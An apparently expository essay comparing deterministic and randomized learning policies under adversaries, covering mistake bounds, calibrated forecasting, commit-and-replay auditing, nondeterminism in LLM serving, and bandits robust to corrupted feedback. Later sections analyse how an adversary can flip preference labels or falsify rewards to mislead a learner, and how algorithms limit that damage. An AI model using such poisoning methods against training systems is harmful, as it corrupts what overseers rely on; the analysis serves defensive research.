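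Raman, Subedi and colleagues (2023) show in *Apple Tasting* that the number of errors depends on which answer brings feedback. If a spam filter gets feedback only on the messages it delivers, it can find one spammer among unlimited genuine senders with a single error, by delivering everything until somebody complains. To find one genuine sender among unlimited spammers, even a randomized filter must make on the order of √T errors in T rounds. They also sort all classes by whether a randomized learner's errors stay bounded, grow as √T or grow as T. Chase and Mehalel find that the same classes fall into the same three groups for deterministic learners.

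When no rule is always right, a deterministic filter can make far more errors than the best rule. Suppose the best rule errs on up to 100 of a million messages. An adversary can then force the filter to make at least 10,000 errors by splitting the messages into 100 phases of 10,000. Each phase has its own rule, which calls every message in that phase genuine and every other message spam. One further rule calls every message spam. If the filter delivers at least 100 messages in every phase, the adversary makes every message spam, and the filter errs at least 10,000 times. Otherwise, the filter delivers fewer than 100 messages in some phase. The adversary can foresee which ones, so it makes them spam and the rest of that phase genuine. The filter is then wrong on all 10,000 messages in the phase, while that phase's own rule is wrong on fewer than 100. As in the routing example, the adversary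 couldn't target the delivered messages this precisely if the filter decided at random.

The table gives the orders of magnitude for a million messages and a hard class, leaving out constants and logarithms.

| Errors of the best rule (k) | Deterministic, √(kT) + √T | Randomized, k + √T |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| 100 | 11,000 | 1,100 |
| 1,000 | 33,000 | 2,000 |
| 10,000 | 101,000 | 11,000 |

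I expect most real spam filters to be in the lower rows, since users mislabel mail and no simple rule fits all of it.

 

The learner does better if it can choose the order of its decisions. In the setting of Devale and colleagues, a company has all its applications at the start and chooses whom to interview next. Suppose the good applicants are those above some unknown test score. If the company interviews from the top score downwards, it makes one error, when it interviews the first applicant below the cutoff. If an adversary picked the order, it could force errors indefinitely by presenting applicants whose scores lay in the range still in doubt.

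The general algorithm first sets aside the rules that would accept only a few of the remaining applicants, since rejecting everyone would cause few errors if one of those rules is right. It then interviews the applicant that most of the other rules would accept. It makes at most 2√(d n log n) + 1 errors on n applicants, where d, the VC dimension, is the size of the largest group of applicants that the rules can divide in every possible way. For 10,000 applicants and d = 3, the bound is about 1,050 errors.

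Depending on the class, the best achievable number of errors stays constant, grows at most as log n, grows roughly as √n, or grows as n. When some rule is always right, deterministic learners achieve all the upper bounds, and the lower bounds also apply to randomized learners. Randomizing could therefore reduce the number of errors by at most a factor of about √(log n).

### Fixed rewards and smoother forecasts

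Deterministic learners also cope well with bandit feedback if nobody is working against them. When each action's rewards come from a fixed distribution, an upper-confidence-bound algorithm can learn without any coins. For each action it computes

average reward so far + √(2 ln t / n)

where t is the number of rounds so far and n the number of times it has tried the action. It then takes the action with the highest total. Suppose that after 1,000 rounds one action has averaged 0.60 over 900 trials and another 0.50 over 100. The totals are about 0.72 and 0.87, so the algorithm tries the second action again, because it knows less about it. Its expected regret grows only as the logarithm of the number of rounds. By Cover's argument, that guarantee fails if an adversary sets the rewards.

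Even in forecasting, a deterministic policy can stay calibrated against an adversary if the calibration test pools nearby forecasts. *Smooth Calibration, Leaky Forecasts, Finite Recall, and Nash Dynamics* gives an example in which the forecast chance of rain was 30.01% on 200 days, of which 10 were rainy, and 29.99% on 100 days, of which 80 were rainy. The forecaster fails the strict test badly because it treats the two forecasts separately. The smooth test pools all 300 days, of which 90, or 30%, were rainy.

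Foster and Hart's deterministic forecaster passes the smooth test even if the adversary sees each forecast before choosing the weather. Against V'yugin's adversary, which makes it rain whenever the forecast is below 50%, a forecaster can pass by alternating between 50.01% and 49.99%. It then rains every other day, and all the forecasts are close to 50%.

*An Elementary Predictor Obtaining 2√T+1 Distance to Calibration* (Arunachaleswaran, Collina and colleagues, 2024) gives a very simple algorithm that forecasts the chance of rain in multiples of 1/m and keeps a running error for each possible forecast. Every day it finds two neighbouring values such that the lower one has not been too high so far and the upper one has not been too low, and announces either of them. At the end of the day, it records the day under the upper value if it rained and under the lower value if it didn't. Each record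 pushes a running error back towards zero, so none ever exceeds 1. The recorded forecasts are therefore nearly calibrated, and the announced ones differ from them by at most 1/m a day. With m = √T, changing the announced forecasts by a total of at most 2√T + 1 over T days would make them perfectly calibrated. Over a million days that is 2,001, or about 0.2 percentage points a day.

Randomizing can't improve on this by more than a constant factor. *A Matching Lower Bound for Online Smooth Calibration* (Ji and Gu, 2026) proves that even an adversary that fixes the weather in advance can force a smooth calibration error of order √T on every forecaster, randomized or not. On the strict test, by contrast, a deterministic forecaster's error can grow in proportion to T.

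Whether the smooth test is good enough depends on how the forecasts are used. In the 300-day example, a traveller who takes an umbrella whenever the forecast is above 30% would carry it on 200 days, only 10 of them rainy, and leave it at home on the other 100, 80 of them rainy. A shop that orders umbrellas in proportion to the forecast would be fine. Many AI systems use a sharp cutoff to turn a score into a decision, so a deterministic forecaster's guarantee is less useful for them.

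### Why operators want identical answers

A deterministic learner's mistake bound holds with certainty, but the value of that certainty depends on how the bound compares with the randomized learner's. In the routing example, the randomized system has a 1% chance of failing to find the right department in its first 920 or so attempts on messages that aren't junk. Even that bad outcome is much better than the 10,000 errors an adversary can always force on the deterministic system. Chase and Mehalel also point out that randomness may be unavailable or hard to obtain, but this is rarely a concern for software that can use a pseudorandom generator.

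Equal treatment is a stronger argument. If a lender approves a random 5% of the applications it would otherwise refuse, two people with identical files may get different decisions, and the lender can't give a reason for the difference. But a deterministic policy treats equal cases equally over time only if the operator freezes it, which stops it from learning from any feedback. The filter that bins a sender's first 1,000 messages and delivers the next one is deterministic, yet it treats identical messages differently.

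Determinism also makes faults easier to find. An engineer can rerun a failing case and see the same failure, and if an output changes after an update, the update must have caused it. If the system's outputs vary from run to run, the engineer needs many runs to tell a real change from ordinary variation.

In *Making every stage of medical device document assessment with large language models deterministic*, Suzuki (2026) measured the size of that variation in one kind of regulated work. Before a medical device goes on sale, experts check whether its documents meet each requirement. A language model could prepare a first assessment with a label such as "Satisfied" or "Not satisfied", a reason and quoted evidence. Suzuki built 70 prompts from public documents on blood glucose meters and sent them to seven commercial models, each through two routes, such as the developer's own service and a cloud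 platform. Each of the 14 deployments received every prompt five times on each of two days.

All 14 deployments gave varying answers to at least one prompt, and 12 changed at least one label. Within a single day, deployments changed their labels on between 0 and 18 of the 70 prompts. One requirement called for at least two meters and at least ten measurements per glucose level on each. Claude Opus 5.5 answered "Satisfied" in one run, citing a study with ten meters, and "Not satisfied" in another, citing a different study in the same document. In the other three runs that day, it answered "Cannot determine". Through Anthropic's own service, this model changed the passages it cited on 23 prompts and its label on 11.

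Users could do little about this. Suzuki asked for temperature zero and a fixed seed wherever possible, but eight deployments rejected temperature zero and four accepted the setting but ignored it. Reducing the models' reasoning, where the service allowed it, increased the number of changed labels in seven of eight deployments. Testing on a single day could also miss changes. Gemini 3.8 Flash gave the same labels in all five runs on each day, but overnight it changed one label through one route and two through the other.

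Suzuki also built a pipeline on an openly available model and ran it on 337 documents, producing 776 assessments. Repeating it on other days, in a different order or on another machine with the same type of graphics processor gave byte-identical output. Switching to a different type of processor changed 34 of the 776 labels. Device makers must keep their records for at least ten years, and the same processor may not be on sale for that long.

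Suzuki's employer sells this pipeline, and nobody outside the company has reproduced the result. The study didn't measure how often the assessments were correct, and a deterministic system can repeat the same mistake forever. The study makes a good case against uncontrolled variation, but it doesn't count against a policy that randomizes on purpose and records how it does so.

Mandl, Mandl and Häusl (2026), in *LLM Non-Determinism in Deterministic Processes*, would let the model's work vary and keep the acceptance test fixed. They think asking for identical outputs is the wrong place to start. Before a run, the operator records the starting point, the model's configuration and the conditions a result must meet. The model can't change these conditions, and no result takes effect until it has met them. The operator also keeps a record of each run, so an auditor doesn't have to reproduce a result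 to find out why it was accepted.

The paper's example is a coding agent that has to make a payment system reject invalid bank account numbers. In one run, the agent writes the check itself, and the code passes all seven conditions. In a second run, it uses a software library that is not on the approved list, and the process rejects the result. In a third, it writes quite different code that also passes, and the process treats the first and third results as equivalent. The method depends on the quality of the conditions. If nobody has specified whether account numbers in lowercase letters are valid, two accepted results may handle them differently. The paper is a proposal and includes no measurements of its own.

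The two approaches suit different tasks. Mandl and colleagues recommend theirs mainly where checking a result takes much less work than producing it, as with code that has to pass existing tests. The only real check on an assessment of medical documents is for an expert to read them. Suzuki argues that in such work a stored output is weaker evidence than one the auditor can regenerate, because the stored output doesn't show whether the validated system would still produce it.

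### What the rules require

Current rules mostly call for records and consistent performance. The table draws on Suzuki's review of the rules for medical products and on the Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026), which replaced the guidance that US banks had used since 2011.

| Rule or guidance | Status | What it asks for | Identical outputs? |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, high-risk systems | Law; applies from 2028 to medical devices that need outside assessment | Logs of events, consistent performance | No |
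| US rules on electronic records (21 CFR Part 11) | Law; the regulator has used discretion in enforcing it since 2003 | Audit trails, reliable and consistent performance | No |
| Annex 22 to the EU's rules on making medicines | Draft, not final in October 2026 | Only deterministic models in critical uses | Yes |
| US and Japanese papers on medical devices with generative AI (2026) | Discussion paper and draft | Evaluation of reproducibility across repeated runs | No |
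| US guidance on models in banks (2026) | Not enforceable | Validation, monitoring, documentation | No |

The AI Act requires high-risk systems to perform "consistently in those respects throughout their lifecycle", referring to accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity. This doesn't require identical outputs, since a system that randomizes 1% of its decisions could have the same accuracy every month. Of the texts in the table, only the draft Annex 22 would exclude such a system, and its drafting group has since discussed admitting generative models on the basis of risk.

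The bank guidance is even less of an obstacle, because it sets no enforceable standards and excludes generative and agentic AI. The consultancy CRA reports in *Model Risk Management Guidance SR 26-2 in the Era of AI* (2026) that the US agencies plan to ask for information on both. For the models it covers, the guidance recommends comparing outputs with actual outcomes. A lender can do this only for loans it granted, so if its policy never grants doubtful loans, it can't make the comparison for them.

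An operator who wants identical outputs therefore usually has to justify them as useful, since the law seldom requires them. The rules are stricter for a policy that keeps learning after its release, whether or not it randomizes. In a 2019 discussion paper, the US Food and Drug Administration called an algorithm "locked" if it gives the same result every time it receives the same input. A deterministic learner that updates after each case doesn't meet that definition.

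### What an auditor can compute, an adversary can compute

An adversary can predict a deterministic policy's next decision from the same information an auditor would use. The policy's mistake bound already covers this case, so an operator can publish all of it without changing the bound. If the bound is acceptable, as it often is when some rule is always right, predictability does no further harm by this measure.

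But a mistake bound counts every error equally, and an adversary that knows when the next error will come can make it more harmful. Suppose a bank refuses one type of application 1,000 times and then approves the next one to see what happens. A fraudster who knows this can submit 1,000 small applications and then a very large one. If the bank instead approved one in 1,000 at random, the fraudster would have to make every application large to be sure of benefiting, and the bank could more easily set and enforce a cap on the size of these trial loans.

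Keeping the algorithm secret offers limited protection, because anyone can test a deterministic policy, and while it isn't learning, a message that gets through once will get through again. To let the auditor predict decisions that the adversary can't, the operator has to give the auditor something the adversary doesn't have, such as a secret seed. A policy that uses a secret seed looks random to everyone else.

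## The case for randomness that can be replayed

An adversary must not know a policy's random draws before acting, but an auditor only needs to check them afterwards. An operator can therefore keep the seed secret while the policy makes its decisions, which prevents outsiders from predicting the draws. Once the operator discloses the seed, anyone with the records can recompute them.

In *Accountable Algorithms*, Kroll, Huey and colleagues (2017) made the legal and technical case for this kind of check. Their standard is procedural regularity, which means the operator fixed a rule in advance and applied it to everyone. One of their examples is choosing which tax returns to audit, where publishing the whole rule would help people evade it. They propose cryptographic commitments, in which the operator publishes a short string computed from a secret. Nobody can work out the secret from the string,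 and the operator can't later produce a different secret that fits it.

### Commit, act, disclose, replay

Take the spam filter that delivers a random 5% of suspect messages, and suppose an auditor wants to check one day's draws. The protocol could run as follows:

1. Before the day starts, the operator picks a long secret number and publishes a commitment to it. It also commits to the policy: the code, the settings and everything the filter has learned so far.
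2. The operator then combines the secret with a public random number that it can't influence, such as the next state lottery result. The combination is the seed.
3. Each suspect message gets the next number in sequence as it arrives. The software computes a draw from the seed and that number, delivers the message if the draw is below 0.05, and logs the message, the propensity and the outcome.
4. Users report mistakes. The operator logs the reports in order, and the policy updates.
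5. At the end of the day, the operator discloses the secret and picks a new one for the next day.
6. The auditor checks that the secret fits the commitment, reruns the policy on the logged messages and reports, and compares the results.

Without the commitment, the operator could decide what to do with a message and then look for a seed that gives that result. This would be easy, since one seed in 20 delivers any given message. The commitment prevents this, but an operator who knows what mail is coming could still search before committing. If a favoured sender's message will be first in the queue, finding a seed that delivers it takes 20 tries on average. The public number makes this search useless because the operator learns the seed only when it is too late to change the secret. The secret is still needed because the adversary can read lottery results too.

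The sequence numbers stop the operator from redrawing during the day, because each numbered message has exactly one draw. If the software generated a fresh value on every request, an operator that disliked a draw could request another and log only the second. The operator should issue a numbered receipt as each message arrives, so that it can't later renumber messages or leave some out of the log. An operator that dislikes a day's results might also claim to have lost the secret, so the auditor should treat a lost secret as a failed audit.

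Numbering messages by arrival gives a spammer who sends the same message 14 times a slightly better than even chance of getting at least one copy through. The operator could instead compute the draw from the message's contents, so that identical messages get identical treatment. But then a spammer who finds a message that gets through can send it a million times before the seed changes.

If the seed leaks early, the policy becomes deterministic for whoever has it, and the results about deterministic learners apply again. In the routing example, an adversary with the seed could make even the randomized system wrong on every message. Frequent seed changes limit the damage. For a policy that makes a million decisions a year, a leaked daily seed exposes about 2,700 of them. The audit still works after a leak because the commitment binds the operator.

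A short secret can be guessed. An ordinary computer can test all of the roughly four billion values of a 32-bit number against the published commitment in minutes. Testing every 256-bit value is infeasible, but the generator must also be designed for cryptography, so that past draws don't reveal later ones.

### The same seed on fresh data

A replay uses the data in the log. An auditor may also want to know whether the operator would have arrived at the same rule from a different sample of customers. Impagliazzo, Lei and colleagues (2022), in *Reproducibility in Learning*, define a property that covers this, now usually called replicability. Take two independent samples S and S′ from the same source and a shared random string r, which plays the part of the seed. An algorithm A is ρ-replicable if

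Pr[A(S; r) = A(S′; r)] ≥ 1 − ρ

Sharing randomness makes it easier to get the same result twice. Suppose a lender and a regulator each estimate a repayment rate from their own sample, get 74.8% and 75.3%, and round to the nearest ten. The lender reports 70% and the regulator reports 80%. More data won't reliably fix this if the true rate is 75%, because the estimates will keep falling on both sides of it. If they first shift the whole rounding grid by the same random amount between 0 and 10 points, a boundary falls between their estimates with probability 0.5/10, so they agree 95% of the time. The rounded figure can be up to five points from the estimate. Halving the chance of disagreement without a coarser grid requires estimates twice as close together, which takes about four times as much data.

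Calibrated forecasting also used random rounding, to keep the adversary from knowing the exact forecast. Here the two parties share the random shift. The guarantee requires both samples to come from the same unchanging source, so it doesn't hold against an adversary who changes the data between samples. The guarantee is most useful when the concern is that a cutoff affecting thousands of people might depend on who happened to be in the lender's sample.

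### Why a language model needs more than a seed

The filter's draws are easy to repeat because software can make them with whole numbers. In a language model, the seed fixes the random number, but the token probabilities it is compared with can still change. Computers round after each addition, so the order of additions affects the total. With three significant digits, 1,000 + 4 + 4 gives 1,000, because 1,004 rounds down each time, while 4 + 4 + 1,000 gives 1,010.

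The order of addition depends on how busy the server is. *CoRun* (Zhao, Yang and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a sum of four numbers. If the graphics processor (GPU) has only this sum to do, it splits the work between two units and computes (a + b) + (c + d). If it has four such sums, it gives each unit whole sums, and a unit adds a + b + c + d from left to right. Different types of GPU also divide the work differently. *Demystifying Numerical Instability in LLM Inference* (Zhu, Thai and colleagues, 2026) traces most of the error to the points where one GPU program, or kernel, passes its results to the next. The kernels mostly calculate with 32 bits but cut their results to 16, and the errors grow from layer to layer.

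*Stochastic CHAOS* (Joshi, Aggarwal and colleagues, 2026) illustrates the effect a small error can have, using an unfinished recipe that calls for "sugar, flour, and". If the model gives "eggs" a probability of 0.500 and "butter" 0.499, a tiny change reverses their order, and a model that always picks the most likely token writes a different recipe.

With sampling, rounding can change the token even when the two tokens' probabilities aren't close. The token changes whenever the random draw falls between the old boundary and the new one. If rounding moves a boundary by 0.001, this happens about once in a thousand tokens, so a 1,000-token answer has about a 63% chance of changing. *Beyond Reproducibility* found shifts of similar size in all four models it tested, on both NVIDIA and Huawei processors.

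Once two runs of the same request differ by one token, the rest of the answer usually differs too. In *LLM-42*, Gond, Kamath and colleagues (2026) ran 350 requests one at a time and then again alongside other traffic. In most cases, hundreds of tokens matched before the first difference, and almost none matched after it.

An operator can avoid part of the problem by making the random draw outside the model. If the model only scores a message, and a separate program then makes the draw that decides whether to deliver it, the auditor can replay the draw exactly from the logged score. The auditor still can't confirm that the model would give the same score again.

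### Making the arithmetic repeat

Batch-invariant kernels, which Thinking Machines proposed in 2025, always add numbers in the same order, however many requests the server is handling. Suzuki tested them by sending 70 prompts to an open model from eight senders at once. With ordinary kernels, the output varied on 58 prompts and the label on five. With batch-invariant kernels, all 350 outputs were identical, and the run took 18% longer.

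The slowdown was larger in other measurements. Gond and colleagues found that the deterministic mode of SGLang, a widely used serving program, processed 24% to 36% fewer tokens per second. Zhao and colleagues measured one generation step for 32 requests at 19.4 milliseconds with ordinary kernels and 88.4 with batch-invariant ones. The slowdown affects every user of the server. In one of Gond and colleagues' tests, a server handling 11 requests produced 931 tokens per second, but only 415 when one of the 11 required a deterministic answer.

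Gond and colleagues therefore built a system, LLM-42, that generates text the fast way and corrects it afterwards:

1. The model generates a few dozen tokens with ordinary kernels, alongside whatever else the server is doing.
2. The model processes these tokens again in a batch of fixed size, so that the additions always happen in the same order.
3. The system keeps the tokens up to the first disagreement, takes the second pass's token at that point and discards the rest.
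4. It replaces the intermediate results it has stored for these tokens with those of the second pass, and generation continues from there.

Each round produces at least one final token, so the system can't get stuck. The method adds little overhead because most tokens pass the check, and because a model can check many tokens in parallel but must generate them one by one. In the test with 11 requests, LLM-42 produced 911 tokens per second. When every request was deterministic, it recomputed at most 11% of the tokens. In that setting, it was faster than SGLang's deterministic mode in seven of eight workloads and 6% slower in the other.

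LLM-42 recomputed about 7% of tokens when it checked 32 at a time and about 46% when it checked 256, because after an early disagreement it has to recompute all the later tokens in that check. But short checks use the processor inefficiently, so LLM-42 checks short stretches from several requests together.

The main drawback for an audit is that the operator must mark a request as deterministic before running it. If the operator used the faster, nondeterministic mode, a later replay may not match the original answer even if nobody did anything wrong. An auditor who wants to pick cases afterwards therefore needs the operator to run every request deterministically.

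CoRun keeps the ordinary kernels but processes each prompt by itself, then generates answers in batches padded to a fixed size. This cut the generation step from 88.4 to 32.6 milliseconds, and the system handled 15% to 324% more tokens than batch-invariant systems. CoRun also ties the random numbers to the request instead of its place in the batch, because otherwise the same seed could give a request different draws depending on what else was running.

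Servers may not be deterministic even in a deterministic mode. *Vosti* (Qin, Du and colleagues, 2026) compared the raw scores behind each token when servers ran the same request in different ways. On Google's small Gemma 3 model, all four deterministic configurations of SGLang and a similar program, vLLM, produced mismatches in every kind of test. One configuration matched in none of the 90 comparisons that varied the size of the pieces into which the server cut the prompt. Mismatched scores can, but need not, change the answer. When Suzuki lowered the limit on piece size and sent eight requests at once, the output changed on 122 of 776 assessments in one run and 114 in another.

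Qin and colleagues define determinism for the whole system. Two requests with the same prompt and the same starting state of the random generator must get identical scores and tokens, whatever else the server is doing. Their engine passed all 5,488 comparisons, and machine-checked proofs cover the engine and its kernels but not the compiler. The engine generates text 1.36 to 3.19 times as fast as vLLM's batch-invariant modes, but more slowly than SGLang's.

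CoRun and Vosti both guarantee identical results only on a fixed configuration. To get matching answers from different types of processor, Zhu and colleagues keep the rounding errors small instead of making them identical. Calculating everything with 32 bits keeps the errors small, but each token takes 4.2 to 13.1 times as long. Their method, HEAL, gave equally consistent answers, with each token taking only 1.7 to 2.2 times as long.

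### What should count as a match

Joshi and colleagues distinguish identical bits, identical distributions and equivalent meaning. These lead to different audits:

| Standard | What the auditor checks | Would a single redrawn decision show up? |
|---|---|---|
| Identical bits | Replaying the recorded input and seed gives exactly the recorded output | Yes |
| Identical distribution | Over many runs, each output comes up about as often as the operator stated | No |
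| Equivalent meaning | The replay leads to the same decision, perhaps in other words | Only if rounding can't explain the change |

Checking whether two distributions are identical takes a lot of data. If a filter delivers 6% of suspect messages instead of the announced 5%, an auditor needs about 4,000 suspect messages for an 80% chance of detecting the difference. But this check can reveal a faulty random generator, whereas a replay would reproduce the fault.

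Joshi and colleagues argue that bitwise-identical output shouldn't be the default goal. A language model defines a distribution over answers, so someone who looks at only one answer per prompt will miss rare failures and misjudge the model's abilities. This is a good argument against running every request at temperature zero, but a much weaker one against replay, because an operator who uses a new seed for each request gets the full variety of answers and can still repeat any one of them. The disagreement is partly about definitions, since Joshi and colleagues define bitwise determinism to exclude sampling, while Qin and colleagues allow it.

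Zhu and colleagues also consider requiring identical bits stricter than necessary. In their tests on medical questions, the chosen answer hardly ever changed as long as the numerical error stayed below a threshold. They assume that the model always takes the most likely token. With sampling, no threshold is completely safe, because a draw can land arbitrarily close to a boundary between two tokens. But the auditor can work out how close it was from the logged draw and probabilities. If a replay fails on a draw within 0.0001 of a boundary, rounding is probably the cause, but a failure on a draw 0.3 away needs another explanation.

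### What outside auditors can still set

Auditors who use a commercial model through its public interface have less control than they did a year ago. Google's *What's new in Gemini 3.6 Flash and 3.5 Flash-Lite* states that, starting with these models, the service ignores the temperature a user sets. It also ignores top_p and top_k, which exclude unlikely tokens. Future generations will return an error if a user sets any of the three. Google advises users who want more determinism to write explicit rules into the system instruction, which may narrow the range of answers but can't make a random draw repeatable. Google's guide to its newer model, *What's new in Gemini 3.8 Flash*, also tells users to remove the three settings.

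Anthropic is moving the same way. EconoTimes' *Anthropic API Version Rejects Requests With Three Sampling Fields* (2026) reports that the API version of October 21 rejects any request that contains one of these settings, even at its default value. Developers can stay on the older version, but that doesn't restore full control. According to AWS's *Claude Fable 5*, that model on Amazon's cloud accepts only a temperature of 1.0 or no temperature setting. In Suzuki's tests in October, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6 Luna rejected temperature zero, as did Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 and Haiku 5.5. OpenAI has offered a seed setting, but Joshi and colleagues note that it promised only "mostly consistent" results.

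Auditors lose less by this than it may seem, because temperature zero never gave them a dependable replay. Claude Haiku 4.5, the only model in Suzuki's study that ran at that setting, still changed its label on four of 70 prompts when run through Anthropic's service. Most users also don't run models at temperature zero, so an auditor learns more about what users get by sending the same request many times at the default setting and counting how often each answer appears.

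An outside auditor can't check a single answer, because that requires the seed, the server's configuration and the type of processor. If a provider redrew an answer until it liked the result, nobody outside could tell. The model may also become unavailable. Firerun's *Gemini 2.5 Calls Reroute to Gemini 3* (2026) reports Google's announcement that it would send requests for Gemini 2.5 Pro to Gemini 3.8 Flash from December 1. An auditor who reran a November decision after that date under the old model name would get a normal-looking answer from a different model.

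Replay therefore requires the provider to commit to seeds and configurations, keep old versions available and rerun requests for the auditor. An operator that can't get this help can run an open model on its own machines and archive the model with the records.

### What a successful replay leaves open

Kroll and colleagues discuss the lottery the United States uses to award some immigrant visas. In May 2011, the State Department told about 22,000 people that they had been selected, then cancelled the results because a programming error had taken about 90% of the winners from the first two days of applications. Replaying the program with the same seed would have picked the same people. That would have confirmed that the department ran the program it had committed to, but it would not have revealed the error. To find the error, somebody had to read the code or compare the winners with the applicants.

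The operator may also have chosen a bad distribution on purpose. A lender that approves 5% of doubtful applications from one district and 0.5% from another would pass every replay. Logged propensities, which also help estimate the outcomes of decisions not taken, show this difference. Someone still has to judge whether the lender can justify it. A replay also can't show that the logged inputs were true. If a clerk typed in the wrong income, the auditor's rerun will use it too.

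People who lose by a draw may not care that it was fair. If a bank refuses one applicant and approves another with an identical file, it can replay the draw to prove to the first that nobody at the bank singled them out, but that doesn't give them a reason for the refusal. Many people accept a lottery for visas because there are far more eligible applicants than places. The bank, however, uses a draw to learn whom it should lend to, and the applicant never agreed to help with that.

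The complaint is weaker if the bank would otherwise have refused both, since the draw then took nothing away from the first applicant. It is stronger if the policy sometimes picks the harmful action at random, for example by refusing people it would normally approve. Granting a trial loan at random can also do harm, because a borrower who can't repay it is left with the debt.

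## What the adversary knows when it sets the feedback

The guarantees for randomized learners in the earlier sections assume that the adversary sets each round's feedback before it sees the learner's random draw. Real opponents often act after seeing it. A hostile rater reads a chatbot's answer before marking it down, and a loan applicant may read the bank's criteria before filling in the form. How much randomizing helps depends on this order, and in some cases a learner does better by showing the draw to the people it judges.

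### When the adversary must guess the draw

Suppose a website shows each visitor one of several advertisements and wants to find the one that attracts the most clicks. Most visitors are genuine, but a competitor also sends bots that never click on the best advertisement. Lykouris, Mirrokni and Paes Leme (2018), in *Stochastic bandits robust to adversarial corruptions*, model such cases as a bandit problem in which each action's rewards come from a fixed distribution and an adversary falsifies some of them. Each round goes as follows:

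1. The learner sets its probabilities, which the adversary knows.
2. Each action receives a reward from its distribution.
3. The adversary sees these rewards and changes any it likes.
4. The learner draws an action and sees only that action's reward, true or false.

The corruption in a round is the largest change the adversary makes to any action's reward, and C is the total over all rounds. If rewards lie between 0 and 1, an adversary that changes some action's reward from 1 to 0 in each of 50 rounds produces C = 50, even if the learner never chose those actions.

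Algorithms that work well on uncorrupted data can fail badly after a small amount of corruption. Active arm elimination, a relative of the upper-confidence-bound algorithm, tries all actions in turn and permanently drops any that looks clearly worse than another. An adversary that falsifies on the order of log T early rounds can make the algorithm drop the best action, after which the algorithm never collects the data that would correct the mistake. Because the schedule is deterministic, the adversary also knows which rounds are worth falsifying.

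*Probabilistic Sequential Shrinking* (Zhong, Cheung and Tan, 2021) gives the example of a drug company that has ten vaccine designs and can afford 1,000 tests, some of which involve unsuitable subjects and give false results. A standard method, Successive Halving, splits the tests into four phases of 250 and drops about half of the remaining designs after each phase. In the first phase it tests each design 25 times, on a fixed schedule. Zhong and colleagues' algorithm keeps the phases but picks a design at random for each test.

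Suppose the adversary can turn ten successes into failures. If it knows the schedule, it spoils ten of the best design's 25 tests, which lowers that design's average score by 0.4. If designs are selected at random, it has to pick ten rounds in which to spoil the best design's result, and on average only one of those rounds tests that design, so its average score falls by about 0.04.

The same calculation works in general. A learner that takes an action with probability q over N rounds collects about qN results on it. An adversary that knows the schedule can use corruption of C to shift the average of those results by up to C/(qN). An adversary that doesn't know it can shift the average by only about C/N, because only a share q of the false results reaches the learner. The shift is smaller by a factor of 1/q, which is the number of designs when all are equally likely to be chosen. Zhong and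 colleagues prove that their algorithm tolerates more corruption per test than Successive Halving by this same factor.

The comparison is between two particular algorithms, so the factor may not hold against every deterministic one. The constants in the guarantee are also large. For ten designs and 1,000 tests, its upper bound on the probability of a bad choice exceeds 1, so the guarantee would be of no use to the drug company.

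Lykouris and colleagues use the same dilution to keep regret low. They run several copies of active arm elimination side by side and consult some only rarely. A copy that the learner consults 1% of the time receives about 1% of the corruption. It learns slowly but reliably, and when it identifies a bad action, it can remove that action from the faster copies.

*Better Algorithms for Stochastic Bandits with Adversarial Corruptions* (Gupta, Koren and Talwar, 2019) presents a simpler method with a much better bound. The algorithm works in epochs of increasing length. After each epoch it estimates the gap between each action and the best one, and in the next epoch it takes each action with probability inversely proportional to the square of that gap. An action with an estimated gap of 0.1 gets 25 times as many trials as one with an estimated gap of 0.5. The algorithm never drops an action, and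 it bases its estimates only on the latest epoch, so the effect of any false data fades.

With K actions, the regret is of order KC plus the sum of 1/gap over the inferior actions, ignoring logarithms. For ten actions, nine of them 0.1 worse than the best, and C = 100, that is 1,000 + 90. For Lykouris and colleagues' algorithm it is 90,000, because their bound multiplies the two terms. Neither algorithm needs C as an input. Lykouris and colleagues also prove that any algorithm with logarithmic regret on uncorrupted data must, under some attacks, have regret that grows at least in proportion to C.

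An operator that knows C doesn't need to randomize. It can widen the confidence intervals of active arm elimination to account for the worst corruption that C allows, so that the algorithm won't drop the best action. Randomizing is therefore most useful here to an operator that doesn't know how much of its data is false.

### When the adversary sees the draw

If the adversary sees which action the learner has drawn before it sets the losses, it can make that action the bad one in every round. Belmega and colleagues' adversary does the same to a deterministic learner whose choices it can predict. By the same count, the regret over T rounds with A actions is at least T − T/A, however the learner randomizes.

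An attacker on a preference-training system usually can't change which answer is better, but it can falsify the labels. With an unlimited budget, it can do just as much damage this way. If answer A is better and the adversary reverses every label, the learner receives the same labels as it would from honest raters in a world where B is better. It behaves the same way in both worlds, so in one of them it chooses the worse answer at least half the time. The adversary doesn't need to see the learner's random draw, since it reverses every label regardless.

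An adversary with a limited budget can do more damage if it sees the random draw before setting the feedback, because it can falsify only results that the learner will see. In the vaccine example, it could wait until the draw picked the best design and falsify only those tests. All ten false results would then reach the learner, and the average would fall by 0.4, as it did with the fixed schedule. Gupta and colleagues' proof does not cover this case, because it requires the corruption in each round to be independent of that round's draw.

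Di, He and Gu (2024), in *Nearly Optimal Algorithms for Contextual Dueling Bandits from Adversarial Feedback*, study what a learner can achieve when the adversary can flip at most C preference labels. In each round, the learner receives a context, such as a user's prompt, and picks two answers. A rater prefers one of them, with a probability that depends on the difference between the answers' scores. The adversary sees both answers and the rater's true preference, then decides whether to flip the label. Earlier work assumed that the adversary corrupts the possible comparisons before the learner chooses a pair, an assumption Di and colleagues consider unrealistic.

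Their algorithm, RCDB, assumes that an answer's score is a weighted sum of d known features, and it has to learn the weights. In each round it does the following:

1. It fits the weights to the labels so far, giving less influence to comparisons about which it was very unsure at the time.
2. For every pair of answers, it adds up the two estimated scores and a bonus for uncertainty about the difference between them.
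3. It shows the pair with the highest total.

A label on an unfamiliar comparison would normally move the estimate most, so flipping it does the most harm. RCDB caps the influence of such labels. The cap is lower when the expected number of flips, C, is larger, and it is set so that all C flips together shift the estimate by about as much as the ordinary noise in honest labels.

The regret, which counts how far both answers fall short of the best one, is of order

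(d√T + dC) / κ

leaving out logarithms. Here κ is the smallest slope of the curve that turns score differences into probabilities. For the usual S-shaped curve, the slope is 0.25 when two answers are equally good but only about 0.018 when their scores differ by 4. Where the curve is that flat, raters nearly always prefer the better answer, so the labels carry little information about how much better it is. A second version of the algorithm removes κ from the √T term that dominates over long runs. It can't remove κ from the corruption term, because an adversary that sees the pair can save its flips for comparisons where the curve is flat.

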